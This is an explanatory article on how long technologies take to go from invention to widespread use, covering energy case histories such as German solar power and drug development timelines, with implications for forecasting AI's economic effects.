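# How long technologies take from invention to widespread use in energy, pharmaceuticals and software, and what this implies for AI

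## What is being timed, from invention to widespread use

Technology diffusion, the spread of a new technology from its first users to the other people and firms that could use it, is usually slow. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) timed 13 energy and consumer technologies and found that most took two to four decades to get from the laboratory to common use. A new drug must pass years of trials in humans before doctors can prescribe it, whereas a software company can offer a finished program to most of the world in a day.

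The delay between invention and widespread use matters for artificial intelligence because a capability changes the economy only once people use it. A model that can draft contracts adds nothing to output while it is still in the laboratory, and little while law firms are deciding whether to buy it. In the opening chapter of its 2026 report, *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, says that invention does not by itself bring growth. Firms and households have to adopt the technology, which often requires new skills, reorganised work and supporting infrastructure, as the car required roads, petrol stations and repair shops.

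A forecast of AI's economic effect therefore needs both a date for the capability and an estimate of the wait that follows. The record of earlier technologies is the obvious source for that estimate, but published figures vary widely. Gross and colleagues give 8 years for the video recorder to go from first sale to a fifth of peak ownership in Britain, and they cite an estimate of 80 to 130 years for clusters of energy technologies to dominate world markets. Both figures may well be right, because they measure different levels of adoption across different areas.

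### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest possible starting point is the discovery of the scientific principle that a technology relies on, but few researchers start there because a principle can lie unused for generations. Invention is the more common choice. Gross and colleagues generally date it to the year when someone conceived a product and tested it at laboratory scale, as with the first working solar cell or the first cathode ray tube that showed a picture. But they date nuclear power to 1941, when a British committee proposed uranium as a source of power, even though no reactor ran until 1942.

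Market introduction comes next. For consumer goods, this is the date customers can first buy the product. For power stations, it is the date the first commercial units supply the grid, excluding demonstration plants and prototypes.

Widespread use is the hardest event to put a date on because no natural moment marks it. Researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choices vary widely. Bento and Wilson end the "formative phase", the early years when people test and improve a technology, at 10% of its eventual saturation level. Rogers's "early majority" covers the stretch from about 15% to 50% of potential adopters. Smil's threshold for a fuel is 25% of the world's energy supply. Gross and colleagues use 20% of the technology's own peak, meaning the largest number of units ever in use or, for power stations, the largest capacity ever installed. They acknowledge that 15% or 50% would also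 have been defensible.

Finally, saturation is when adoption levels off and nearly everyone who will ever use the technology already does. WIPO notes that even very successful innovations rarely reach all possible users.

### Counting users and measuring use

Adoption is a single decision by a person, firm or country to start using a technology, and diffusion is the combined result of those decisions across a population. The two are measured differently. Economists comparing countries define an adoption lag as the time from a technology's invention anywhere to its first use in a given country, so the lag can end while almost nobody there has the technology.

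Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are an extreme case. Measured by first use, they finished spreading across countries almost immediately. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. By mid-2023 it had roughly 500 million unique users a month, equal in number to about an eighth of the world's workforce.

Intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use a technology, is a separate measure. WIPO warns that a 50% adoption rate among firms is a poor guide to economic impact if most of those firms barely use the technology. Suppose half the firms in each of two countries have adopted an AI system, and adopters use it for 2% of their work in one country and 40% in the other. If the firms are of similar size, AI is used in 1% of all work in the first country and 20% in the second, but the two would look the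 same in a survey that records only whether firms use AI. WIPO left generative AI out of its intensity estimates because the record is still too short for the method.

### The S-curve

When researchers plot the share of potential users who have adopted a technology over time, they usually get an S-shaped curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced this shape in the spread of hybrid corn across American states, and later researchers found it for many other technologies. The start is slow partly because potential users wait to see how the early ones fare.

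The standard formula for the S is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

Here share(t) is the proportion of possible users who have the technology in year t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling at which the curve flattens. The midpoint m is the year in which the share is half of K, and r is a yearly growth rate that sets how steep the curve is.

The formula follows from a growth rule that *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) traces to population biology. The share grows at a rate of r × share × (1 - share/K). While hardly anyone has the technology, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As the share approaches the ceiling K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

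The time that the climb takes depends only on r. Rearranging the formula gives

share / (K - share) = exp(r(t - m))

The left-hand side equals 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. At an exponential growth rate of r, that takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r. The climb lasts about 44 years if r is 0.1 per year and about 9 years if r is 0.5.

The choice of levels matters as much here as the choice of events does elsewhere. For a logistic curve with growth rate r, *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) gives the time between any two fractions of the ceiling, p1 and p2, as ln[(1 - p1)p2 / ((1 - p2)p1)] / r. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) fits logistic curves to the number of internet addresses per person in 1,647 cities. It finds that growth from 1% to 99% of the ceiling takes an average of 16.1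 years within a country, compared with estimates of about 100 years for steam power and 60 for electrification. Measured from 10% to 90%, the same curve takes 7.7 years. The ceiling, or saturation level, is only 0.32 addresses per person, roughly one for a household of three.

The logistic curve has limits as a forecasting tool. It describes adoption well once a technology has finished spreading, but it doesn't explain what drove the spread. Some technologies also spread in several waves, with stalls in between.

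### Solar power in Germany

The time solar power took to reach widespread use in Germany depends on the starting event. According to Gross and colleagues, researchers established the photovoltaic effect, the production of electricity from light, in selenium in the late 1870s. Three scientists at Bell Laboratories in the United States made a practical silicon cell in 1954, and commercial supply to the German grid began in 1991. In 2009 Germany had 10.6 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, which exceeded the study's threshold of 7.9 GW, or 20% of the 39.3 GW peak. Solar power therefore took about 130 years from the selenium research, 55 years from the silicon cell, or 18 years from the start of commercial supply.

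All three figures are accurate, and someone who wanted to argue that AI will spread slowly, or quickly, could quote whichever suited.

The dates also depend on judgement. Bell Laboratories built an outdoor module to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955, and other commercial uses followed, so counting all solar cells, not only those connected to a grid, would put market introduction some 35 years earlier. The 1991 date marks the start of Germany's "1000 roofs" programme, which paid 70% of the costs and put 5.3 megawatts on about 2,100 private homes by 1995. The programme could be counted as either a commercial launch or a large demonstration.

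The choice of end point is at least as questionable. Gross and colleagues date widespread use of solar power in Germany to 2009, when solar panels supplied only about 1% of the country's electricity. In the first half of 2026 they supplied 18.2% of its generation, according to PV Tech's *German solar PV generation up 10% year-on-year in the first half of 2026* (2026). Gross and colleagues had a fair reason to measure solar power against its own peak, since nobody expects one source to provide all of a country's power. Still, a forecaster interested in economic importance would hardly count 1% as widespread use.

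### Failures and unfinished cases

Two errors recur in evidence of this kind, and both tend to make the wait look shorter than it is.

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues acknowledge choosing technologies already in wide use, largely because good data existed for them. Their results therefore measure how long successful technologies took, but a forecaster doesn't know whether a new invention will succeed. If five of ten inventions reach widespread use, after 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years, and the other five never do, the median among the successes is 30 years, but only three of the ten, rather than half, are in widespread use by then. This bias matters less for chatbots, which are already popular, than for particular AI applications whose success is still uncertain.

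The other error is to treat a technology that is still spreading as if it had finished. In the German solar figures, the 39.3 GW "peak" was the capacity in 2015, the latest year in the data. Germany had added about 7.4 GW in 2010 but little more than 1 GW in 2015, so the slowdown could easily have been mistaken for the flat top of the S-curve, but growth later picked up again. *Growth in renewable energy in 2025* (2026), a release from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts capacity at 117 GW at the end of 2025 and the official target at 215 GW by 2030. PV Tech reports that capacity had reached 124.9 GW by mid-2026.

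A higher peak raises the 20% threshold and moves the date on which Germany crossed it:

| Clock starts at | 20% of 2015 capacity (crossed in 2009) | 20% of end-2025 capacity (crossed in 2011) | 20% of the 2030 target (crossed in 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic effect, late 1870s | about 130 years | just over 130 years | about 140 years |
| Silicon cell, 1954 | 55 years | 57 years | 64 years |
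| First commercial grid supply, 1991 | 18 years | 20 years | 27 years |

Tripling the peak adds only two years because the threshold fell in the steep part of the curve. Capacity grew by almost 75% in 2010, to around 17.3 GW (Bundesnetzagentur, 2011), and at that pace it triples in about two years. If Germany meets its 2030 target, the correction grows to nine years, because the higher threshold falls in the slow period that followed this rapid growth. The size of this error therefore varies a good deal from case to case, and for German solar power it is much smaller than the effect of choosing a different starting event.

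LED light bulbs are a starker example. Gross and colleagues list them at 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, but note that LEDs made up only 0.6% of the light fittings in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the threshold. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They would record the LED figure as "more than 24 years" and keep it separate from the completed cases.

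Leaving out unfinished cases does not solve the problem either. A list of successes drawn up in 2018 can include a technology invented in 1990 only if it became widespread within 28 years, while one invented in 1900 could have taken up to 118. Newer technologies on such a list will therefore appear to spread faster even if the actual speed has not changed. Gross and colleagues found faster spread among their more recent products, and they rightly ask for a larger sample before anyone relies on this result. The speed-up may be partly real, since adoption lags between countries have also shortened, and measuring those lags requires only the date of first use, not an estimate of the peak.

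The ceiling, K, is hard to know in advance. While the share is far below K, the logistic formula reduces to K × exp(r(t - m)). Doubling K and moving the midpoint later by ln(2)/r years leaves that expression unchanged, so forecasters can estimate the growth rate from early data but learn almost nothing about where growth will end. They have to assume a ceiling. In *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023), for instance, the logistic model sets it at the size of the entire car fleet, which assumes that every car will eventually be electric, a reasonable guess. For generative AI, the ceiling could be every adult, every firm, or every hour of work that a computer could do, and adoption would reach 20% of each on a different date.

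## Energy: dated case histories

Timing matters to energy researchers because a power source invented today will do little to meet a 2050 emissions target if it takes 40 years to spread. Gross and colleagues compiled their 13 cases with that problem in mind. They dated each invention by when it first appeared anywhere in the world, then followed its spread in one early market, such as Denmark for wind turbines. They used world figures for LCD televisions and lithium-ion batteries, which spread through many countries at once.

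| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | 20% of peak | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED bulb, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not reached by 2016 | more than 24 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
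| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode ray tube television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas power station, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The technologies took between 20 and 69 years to go from invention to widespread use, with a median of 32 years if LED bulbs are counted as taking 24. The median time was 18 years before the first sale and 18 years after it. The four electricity technologies took a median of 43 years, while the nine consumer and end-use products took a median of 27.

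Gross and colleagues also split the nine products by whether they replaced something people already used. The five replacements, such as the LCD television, took a median of 27 years, and the four products that created a new market took 35.5. This comparison is weak evidence, because two of the four, the cash machine and the video recorder, took less than 30 years.

### Testing the medians

Many of the dates involve a choice. Gross and colleagues trace the cash machine to 1964, when two British firms worked on a punched-card system for dispensing oil to tanker drivers. Barclays installed its first machines in London in 1967, but the researchers date market introduction to 1971, when manufacturers began to sell cash machines more widely. They date the mobile phone from when Bell Laboratories presented the concept, but the video recorder from when the American firm Ampex released a working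 machine, a much later stage of development. Nobody had counted the LCD televisions in use, so the researchers estimated the number from shipments. The threshold falls between 2007 and 2009, depending on whether a set is assumed to last 3 years or 10.

These choices mostly shift a total by a few years, but measuring against peak stock can shift it by decades. The car is the clearest example. The number of household vehicles in the United States peaked in the data at 258 million in 2014, and it first passed a fifth of that in 1954, when cars had already been common for years. The date is so late because the fleet kept growing for another 60 years as population and incomes rose. The population roughly doubled over that period, so cars per person in 1954 had already reached about 40% of their 2014 level.

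Later growth also pushes back the date at which lithium-ion batteries count as widespread, though to a lesser extent. They made up half of rechargeable battery sales by 1998, but they count as widespread only from 2006 because the capacity in use went on to quadruple by 2016.

Removing the car, an extreme case, lowers the median only from 32 years to 30.5. LED bulbs, the unfinished case, could change it more. If they crossed the threshold by 2024, 32 years after their invention, the median stays at 32. If they cross in 2031 or later, it rises to 39, the time taken by the next completed case. If they cross between those years, the median is the number of years they took.

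The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard medical tool for handling unfinished cases, gives a median of 39 years from the same data. It estimates the share of technologies not yet in widespread use after each completed case. That share is 51% after 32 years and 42% after 39, so it first drops below half at 39 years. A fair range for the median is therefore 32 to 39 years. Power stations still take longer than products after this correction, since the median for the nine products rises to 29 years at most, compared with 43 for electricity.

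No such correction is possible for the failed technologies missing from the list.

### The formative phase

A technology that took 40 years to reach widespread use could have grown slowly throughout, or barely grown for a long time and then spread quickly. Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, tried to distinguish these patterns by timing the formative phase of 16 technologies, from the stationary steam engine to the compact fluorescent bulb.

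They compared three possible starting points: the first prototype, the first use outside a laboratory, and the first sale that led to continuous production. They also compared several end points: the 10% of eventual saturation that Gross and colleagues cite, the year in which new units reached 10% of their eventual maximum size, the year of the steepest fall in cost, and the point at which weaker manufacturers left the industry. Their preferred measure runs from the start of continuous sales to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Its advantage is that researchers can calculate it while a technology is still spreading.

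On this measure the formative phase lasted 22 years on average, or 18 excluding the stationary steam engine, which took 85. The mobile phone took 14 years, wind power 15, the compact fluorescent bulb 20 and the car 23. The car's formative phase therefore ended around 1911, more than four decades before Gross and colleagues count it as widespread.

For some technologies, the estimate varies widely with the choice of start and end dates. The estimate for wind power rises from 15 years to 115 with the earliest start and the latest end, because inventors were generating electricity from wind in the late 19th century but continuous sales began only in the 1970s.

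Three of the four shortest phases belong to technologies that took shape around the Second World War: catalytic cracking in oil refineries (4 years), jet aircraft (7) and nuclear power (13). Military demand was strong and largely indifferent to price, and firms shared their intellectual property. Bento and Wilson conclude that strong demand and heavy technical effort together can shorten this phase. They also found longer phases for technologies that needed new infrastructure, although they decided themselves which technologies to put in that category.

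Surprisingly, they found almost no correlation between the length of the formative phase and the length of the growth that followed. Forecasters can therefore infer little from a technology's slow start about how fast it will spread afterwards.

### From exponential to linear growth

Shell researchers Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh proposed a rule for that later growth in *Nature* in 2009. In their account, a new energy source grows by about 25% a year in its early decades, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy, a level they call "materiality". After that, it adds roughly the same amount each year.

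An energy source with a 1% share that is growing by 25% a year gains a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. It would take 36 years to reach 10% if it gained that same amount every year, but only about 10 years if its share kept growing by 25% a year.

Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) recounts that the climate researcher Glen Peters disputed the rule. He argued that older energy sources, except nuclear power, still grow exponentially, but more slowly because they crowd one another out. Renewables would have more room to keep growing if they displaced fossil fuels instead of adding to them.

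Shell replied that if solar power doubled about every three years until it met all of the world's energy demand in 2040, manufacturers would by then be able to make 18,000 gigawatts (GW) of panels a year. Almost all of that capacity would fall idle once that demand was met, so investors would stop building factories much earlier. In Shell's alternative scenario, production levels off at around 3,000 GW a year and solar power reaches the same goal some 30 years later.

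Shell sells oil and gas and has a stake in the answer, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In its model, panels last 35 years. A stock of 105,000 GW then needs 3,000 GW of replacements a year, and an industry that makes 3,000 GW a year takes 35 years to build that stock. More generally, if manufacturers build only enough factories to meet eventual replacement demand, installing the full stock takes about one product lifetime, which is decades for power stations and a few years for phones.

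Solar power has since provided a test of the rule. According to figures from the think tank Ember, reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, 30% more than the year before and nearly 9% of the world's electricity demand. That is about 10 exajoules, or roughly 1.6% of the world's total energy. Solar power had therefore passed 1% by 2024, and its growth the following year was the fastest in eight years. Some statisticians count the fuel that a power station would have burned for the same output, which gives a higher share and would put the crossing even earlier.

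Linear growth in solar capacity may now be starting, later than Kramer and Haigh's rule implies. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world to install 547 GW of solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. Linear growth means that yearly additions stay flat, and the agency expects additions of 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025.

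This slowdown comes from a shortage of profitable demand, which is closer to Peters's crowding than to the fear of idle factories that Shell described. China now makes solar producers sell their power on the open market at far lower prices, and operators in several large markets sometimes have to switch panels off to protect the grid. The forecasts are also uncertain, and the research firm BloombergNEF cut its estimate for 2026 from 649 GW in August to 556 GW in November.

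### The dispute over fast transitions

In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool, a researcher in energy policy, challenged the view that energy technologies spread slowly by publishing ten cases of rapid change. They included improved cookstoves in China, bottled gas for cooking in Indonesia, French nuclear power, and Brazilian "flex-fuel" cars, which run on petrol or ethanol.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet replied in the same year, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, that Sovacool was comparing unlike things. One of their objections is that he measured transitions only up to 25% of the market, while the historical studies he was arguing against measured them up to 50%. When they double his times to compensate, eight of his cases take 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 years for transitions in Western Europe in the 20th century.

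Doubling Sovacool's times to convert from a 25% threshold to a 50% threshold is too large a correction. His examples reportedly start from at least 1% of the market, and on a logistic curve the climb from 1% to 50% takes only 1.3 times as long as the climb from 1% to 25% (ln(99)/r versus ln(33)/r). Doubling would be right for a curve that started at 10%. With the smaller correction, his cases take about 4 to 21 years, so the choice of threshold explains little of the gap.

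Their criticism of the Brazilian car example is stronger. Flex-fuel models made up about 90% of new car sales in 2009, which Sovacool treated as a nearly complete transition. But in 2010 they were only 40% of the cars on the road, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. The stock of cars changes much more slowly than sales, which can shift in a year or two.

The most damaging objection is that his cases leave out the formative phase, because most of the countries on his list adopted technologies that others had already spent years improving. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, found that energy technologies generally spread faster in later regions than in the region where they were first sold, though often less widely. As a crude estimate, adding the average formative phase of 22 years to the corrected range gives 26 to 43 years,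 which removes most of the apparent speed.

Grubler and colleagues also point out that failed transitions are missing from the cases. Household cooking fuels changed quickly in China and Indonesia, but India had seen no comparable change when they replied, despite many programmes.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sovacool's cases are good evidence that a country can replace one device with a proven alternative in less than two decades if users benefit immediately, but poor evidence about how quickly a technology spreads when it has only just left the laboratory, or how quickly a whole energy system can change. Grubler and colleagues accept that particular places and sectors can change fast, and they suggest asking what a rapid transition requires instead of how long one takes.

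### Why power technologies are slow

The long life of existing equipment is the simplest cause. A power station runs for decades, and its owner has little reason to scrap it early. Even when a regulation changes every new product, the old ones stay in use until they wear out. When the United States required catalytic converters in cars, all new cars had them within a year, but they took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%, as Grubler and colleagues note.

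The size of each unit is a second possible cause. Engineers learn by building, so an industry that builds a few enormous plants gets fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Wilson measured how many years manufacturers took, and how many units they built, before new units reached 10% of the eventual maximum size. Coal power took about 50 years and more than 775 units, and Danish wind power took at least 15 years and more than 1,400 turbines.

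Danish wind firms kept their turbines small for two decades and then enlarged them quickly. Vestas's biggest model went from 0.7 megawatts in 1997 to 3 megawatts in 2002. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands pushed for large turbines early on, but those efforts did not produce a lasting industry.

Builders of nuclear plants completed only 25 reactors, over about 10 years, before they began making them larger. Wilson argues that this rapid growth in size made reactors more complex and expensive, which helped stall the industry in the late 1970s.

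The statistical evidence on unit size is weaker than these case histories. Bento and Wilson expected larger units to have longer formative phases and found, if anything, the opposite. Wartime demand probably explains much of this, since the largest units in their sample were the refineries and reactors. The length of the formative phase also depends on how its end is defined. For coal power, it is 9 years if the phase ends at 2.5% of the market, and 50 years if it ends when the units become large. On this evidence, unit size delays the arrival of mature, cheap plants more clearly than it delays first adoption.

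New infrastructure has a better-documented effect. Grubler and colleagues compare railways and other transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, timing the climb from 10% to 90% of the final level:

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the rail network | 54 years | 37 years |
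| Building all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

The times are very close, even though the two countries had opposite economic systems. This suggests that the amount of new infrastructure matters more than who makes the decisions, although two countries and one sector are limited evidence. A chatbot resembles the new locomotive because it runs on phones and networks people already have, while the power supply for its data centres is nearer the bottom of the table.

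The remaining cause is weak demand, which especially affects clean power. A customer who buys a flat-screen television gets something visibly better, but wind power runs the same appliances as coal power, and most of the benefit of lower emissions goes to other people.

The economic historian Roger Fouquet reviewed energy transitions between 1500 and 1920 in *The slow search for solutions* (2010). He found that new fuels usually began with a small group of buyers who would pay extra for a better service, which gave producers time to improve the technology until it could compete on price. The whole process took more than 100 years on average, including nearly 50 for diffusion. Fouquet expects low-carbon energy to need government protection in place of those early buyers, possibly for decades, because consumers tend to let others pay for it.

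Private benefit also affects how quickly industrial equipment spreads, according to two classic studies cited by Grubler and colleagues. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations and Stephen Davies studied 22. The time from 10% to 90% adoption ranged from 2 years for the tin can in American brewing to 52 years for an electric humidity gauge in British textile mills. Differences in investment size, expected profit and industry accounted for much of that range. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much to install had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

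Indonesia's switch to bottled gas fits this pattern well. The government gave away the stoves and subsidised the fuel, so households paid little for an immediate improvement.

### Small units made in large numbers

Solar panels avoid several of these obstacles. A factory can make millions of identical panels and improve the design as it goes, and a buyer can install ten or a million. The world installed 634 GW of solar in 2025, or well over a billion panels at a typical 500 watts each. That year's installations were nearly three times the 230 GW that, by Shell's figures, was operating worldwide in 2015.

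Solar power contributed more than 25% of the growth in global energy supply in 2025, more than any other source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. This was the first time a modern renewable source had led that growth.

Technologies built in small units still had long early phases. Solar power took 37 years to get from the silicon cell to Germany's first commercial grid supply. By the dates in the table, that is longer than any other technology in Gross and colleagues' list took to reach its market, except gas power stations in Britain, which regulation delayed. Lithium-ion batteries, also small and easy to mass-produce, took 12 years to reach the market and another 15 to reach the threshold. Bento and Wilson also found fairly long formative phases among small products, including 25 years for the bicycle and 35 for the electric bicycle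 in China. Mass production seems to speed up growth once a product is good and cheap enough to sell widely, but to do much less in the years before that.

Rapid growth in new equipment also does not quickly remove the old. Wind and solar power together grew fivefold in the decade to 2025, while the use of coal rose by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

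## Pharmaceuticals: trial and approval records

Drug development is better documented than the development of energy technologies. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must test it on people and then apply for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator. Both steps produce dated documents, so researchers can measure how long these steps took for hundreds of drugs instead of a dozen. Data firms also count the drugs that fail, whereas Gross and colleagues' list of energy technologies leaves out failures.

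Published estimates of the wait for a new drug still range from 8 to 44 years. As with German solar power, the estimates differ largely because researchers start counting from different points.

### The path of a new drug

Most new drugs begin with research on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might block or stimulate. *Government as the First Investor in Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (Cleary, Jackson and Ledley, 2020) classed 74% of 356 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019 as products of this approach. The rest are "phenotypic" drugs, which scientists found by noticing that a substance had a useful effect on living things, and explained later, if at all.

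Once chemists have a target, they look for a compound that acts on it, then test the compound in the laboratory and in animals. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an industry estimate that one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of approval below 1% for a product at this preclinical stage.

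Three phases of human trials follow, then the regulator's review:

| Stage | Question | Typical length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound and animal tests | Is the compound promising and safe enough to try in people? | roughly 3 to 6 years | no reliable figure |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers? | about 2 years | 47–52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | about 3 years | 28–39% |
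| Phase 3 | Does it work in a rigorous comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment? | about 3 years | 55–64% |
| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 6 to 10 months | 86–92% |

Cleary and colleagues give a median time to approval of 9 years from the start of Phase 1, 7 from the start of Phase 2 and 4 from the start of Phase 3. Subtracting one median from another gives the length of each phase, including any gap before the next, but these lengths are approximate because the medians come from different sets of drugs. The review times are the FDA's goals, 10 months for a standard application and 6 for a priority one, as reported in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022).

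The preclinical estimate is even rougher. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024), a presentation from the health-data company IQVIA, puts the median time from a drug's first patent or first human trial to its US launch at 11 to 16 years, depending on the year. Trials and review take 8 to 10 of those years, and the table shows the remainder as the preclinical estimate.

The success rates come from two data firms, Norstella and IQVIA, whose figures differ. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports lower rates than IQVIA for the three trial phases and a higher rate for review, which together give a new Phase 1 drug a 6.7% chance of approval. Aitken, using IQVIA's data, gives 11.9% for the same decade, 2014 to 2023. A little of the gap comes from the method of calculation, because 11.9% is an average of ten yearly rates, and multiplying IQVIA's four ten-year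 averages gives about 11%. The rest presumably reflects which projects each firm includes and when it counts a project as failed.

The chance of approval varies widely around the average, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer paper behind Norstella's figures.

Doctors still have to start prescribing a drug after it is approved, and this stage is the least studied. Antman and colleagues (1992) found that experts took six years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs as standard treatment for heart attacks after the evidence supported them. Fast uptake is not always a good sign, though, since the same paper found that doctors had widely given another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

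### Eight years from first human test to approval

Brown and colleagues measured clinical development time, from a drug's first test in humans to its marketing approval. They found usable dates in FDA review documents for 405 of the 440 innovative drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time was 8.3 years, and it barely changed over the period.

Development time varied widely between drugs. Osimertinib, a lung cancer treatment, took 984 days, while some drugs took more than 20 years. Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor took 1,043 days, although each of the company's earlier drugs for the disease had taken more than 2,000. Experience with a disease and with the regulator seems to help, much as experience helped Danish wind turbine makers.

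Other sources give longer times. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, reports an average of 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, but a few very slow drugs raise an average. IQVIA's more recent medians were 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, as listed in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

Development may therefore have slowed since the period Brown and colleagues studied, though the yearly changes are somewhat uncertain. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years, and IQVIA revised it down by almost five months a year later. Neither series suggests that drugs are getting through trials faster than they did 15 years ago.

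### Thirty-six years from the start of research

A clock that starts with the first human test misses all the science that made the drug possible. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, tried to include it by counting publications. For each drug they searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for work on the drug's target, and fitted a curve to the running total:

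log N = log L / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the eventual total, r is a growth rate and t0 is the midpoint. This is the logistic formula again, applied to the logarithm of the number of papers instead of a share of users.

On this curve, research "initiates" where log N accelerates most, at t0 - 1.32/r, when log N is 21% of its final value. It becomes "established" where log N slows most, at t0 + 1.32/r, when log N is 79% of its final value. Between these dates, N grows exponentially. For a target that eventually attracts 10,000 papers, research initiates at about 7 papers and becomes established at about 1,400. The "established" date marks the end of exponential growth, and most of the papers come after it.

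For the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor, the curve places the take-off in 1976, when geneticists were first trying to trace the disease through families. Scientists identified the protein that ivacaftor acts on only in the 1980s. The FDA approved the drug in 2012, 36 years after the take-off.

The FDA approved 138 new drugs between 2010 and 2014, and 102 of them had a known target on which the number of papers followed a growth curve. For those 102, research on the target became established a median of 25 years after it took off, human trials began after 28 or 29 years, and approval came after 36. None of these drugs was approved before research on its target was established.

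The figure depends heavily on the method. When Cleary and colleagues, from the same research group, extended the work to 232 drugs approved up to 2019, the median rose to 44 years. The newer drugs were approved only a few years later, so much of the increase probably comes from revised literature searches and a different mix of drugs.

McNamee and colleagues also found that drugs whose trials began before the research was established averaged 11.5 years from first trial to approval, against 8.5 for drugs whose trials began later. The researchers suggest that companies pick better targets and design better trials once the biology is well understood.

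Part of this gap is probably a statistical artefact. A drug is placed in the early group if the "established" date fell during its trials, and a long series of trials is more likely than a short one to contain any given date. The early group would therefore have longer tr ​​times on average even if the maturity of the research had no effect. If trial times have a standard deviation of 3 to 4 years, which is plausible given their range of 4 to 20, this alone would produce a gap of roughly 1 to 2.5 years.

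The phenotypic drugs support this suspicion. Discovering them doesn't require understanding a target, so McNamee and colleagues expected no link with maturity. The 15 in the sample still showed a gap of 3.5 years, although a group that small could show one by chance.

Even if starting early does add three years to development, a company that starts five years sooner would still finish two years ahead, provided the drug works. The greater danger is that the drug will fail. In earlier studies by the same group, all the antibody and gene therapy projects that companies began early in those technologies' growth failed.

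### Twenty-four years to a famous result

According to Science-Based Medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) identified studies published between 1990 and 2004 that claimed a treatment was beneficial and had more than 1,000 citations. For each treatment, they then looked for the first paper or patent that described how to make or isolate the substance. The median gap between that description and the first highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

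Treatments that later held up took a median of about 17 years, compared with 44 years for those that later studies contradicted or found to be weaker than first claimed. Many in the second group were old substances, such as vitamin E and oestrogens, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they saved lives. Their times mostly reflect how long the substances had existed before someone made an exaggerated claim about them, so the 17-year median is a better guide to how long a useful treatment takes.

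### The familiar 17 years

Doctors and health officials often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. A 2011 review of 23 papers on delays in medical research traced the number to several sources that had measured different things.

Balas and Boren (2000) estimated that it takes 17 years from a researcher submitting results to a journal to doctors using them, by adding up times from separate studies of each step. One step took 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues (2003) started from recent papers on the care of newborn babies and followed the citations back through four generations of research, which spanned 13 to 21 years depending on the treatment. Wratschko (2009) gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

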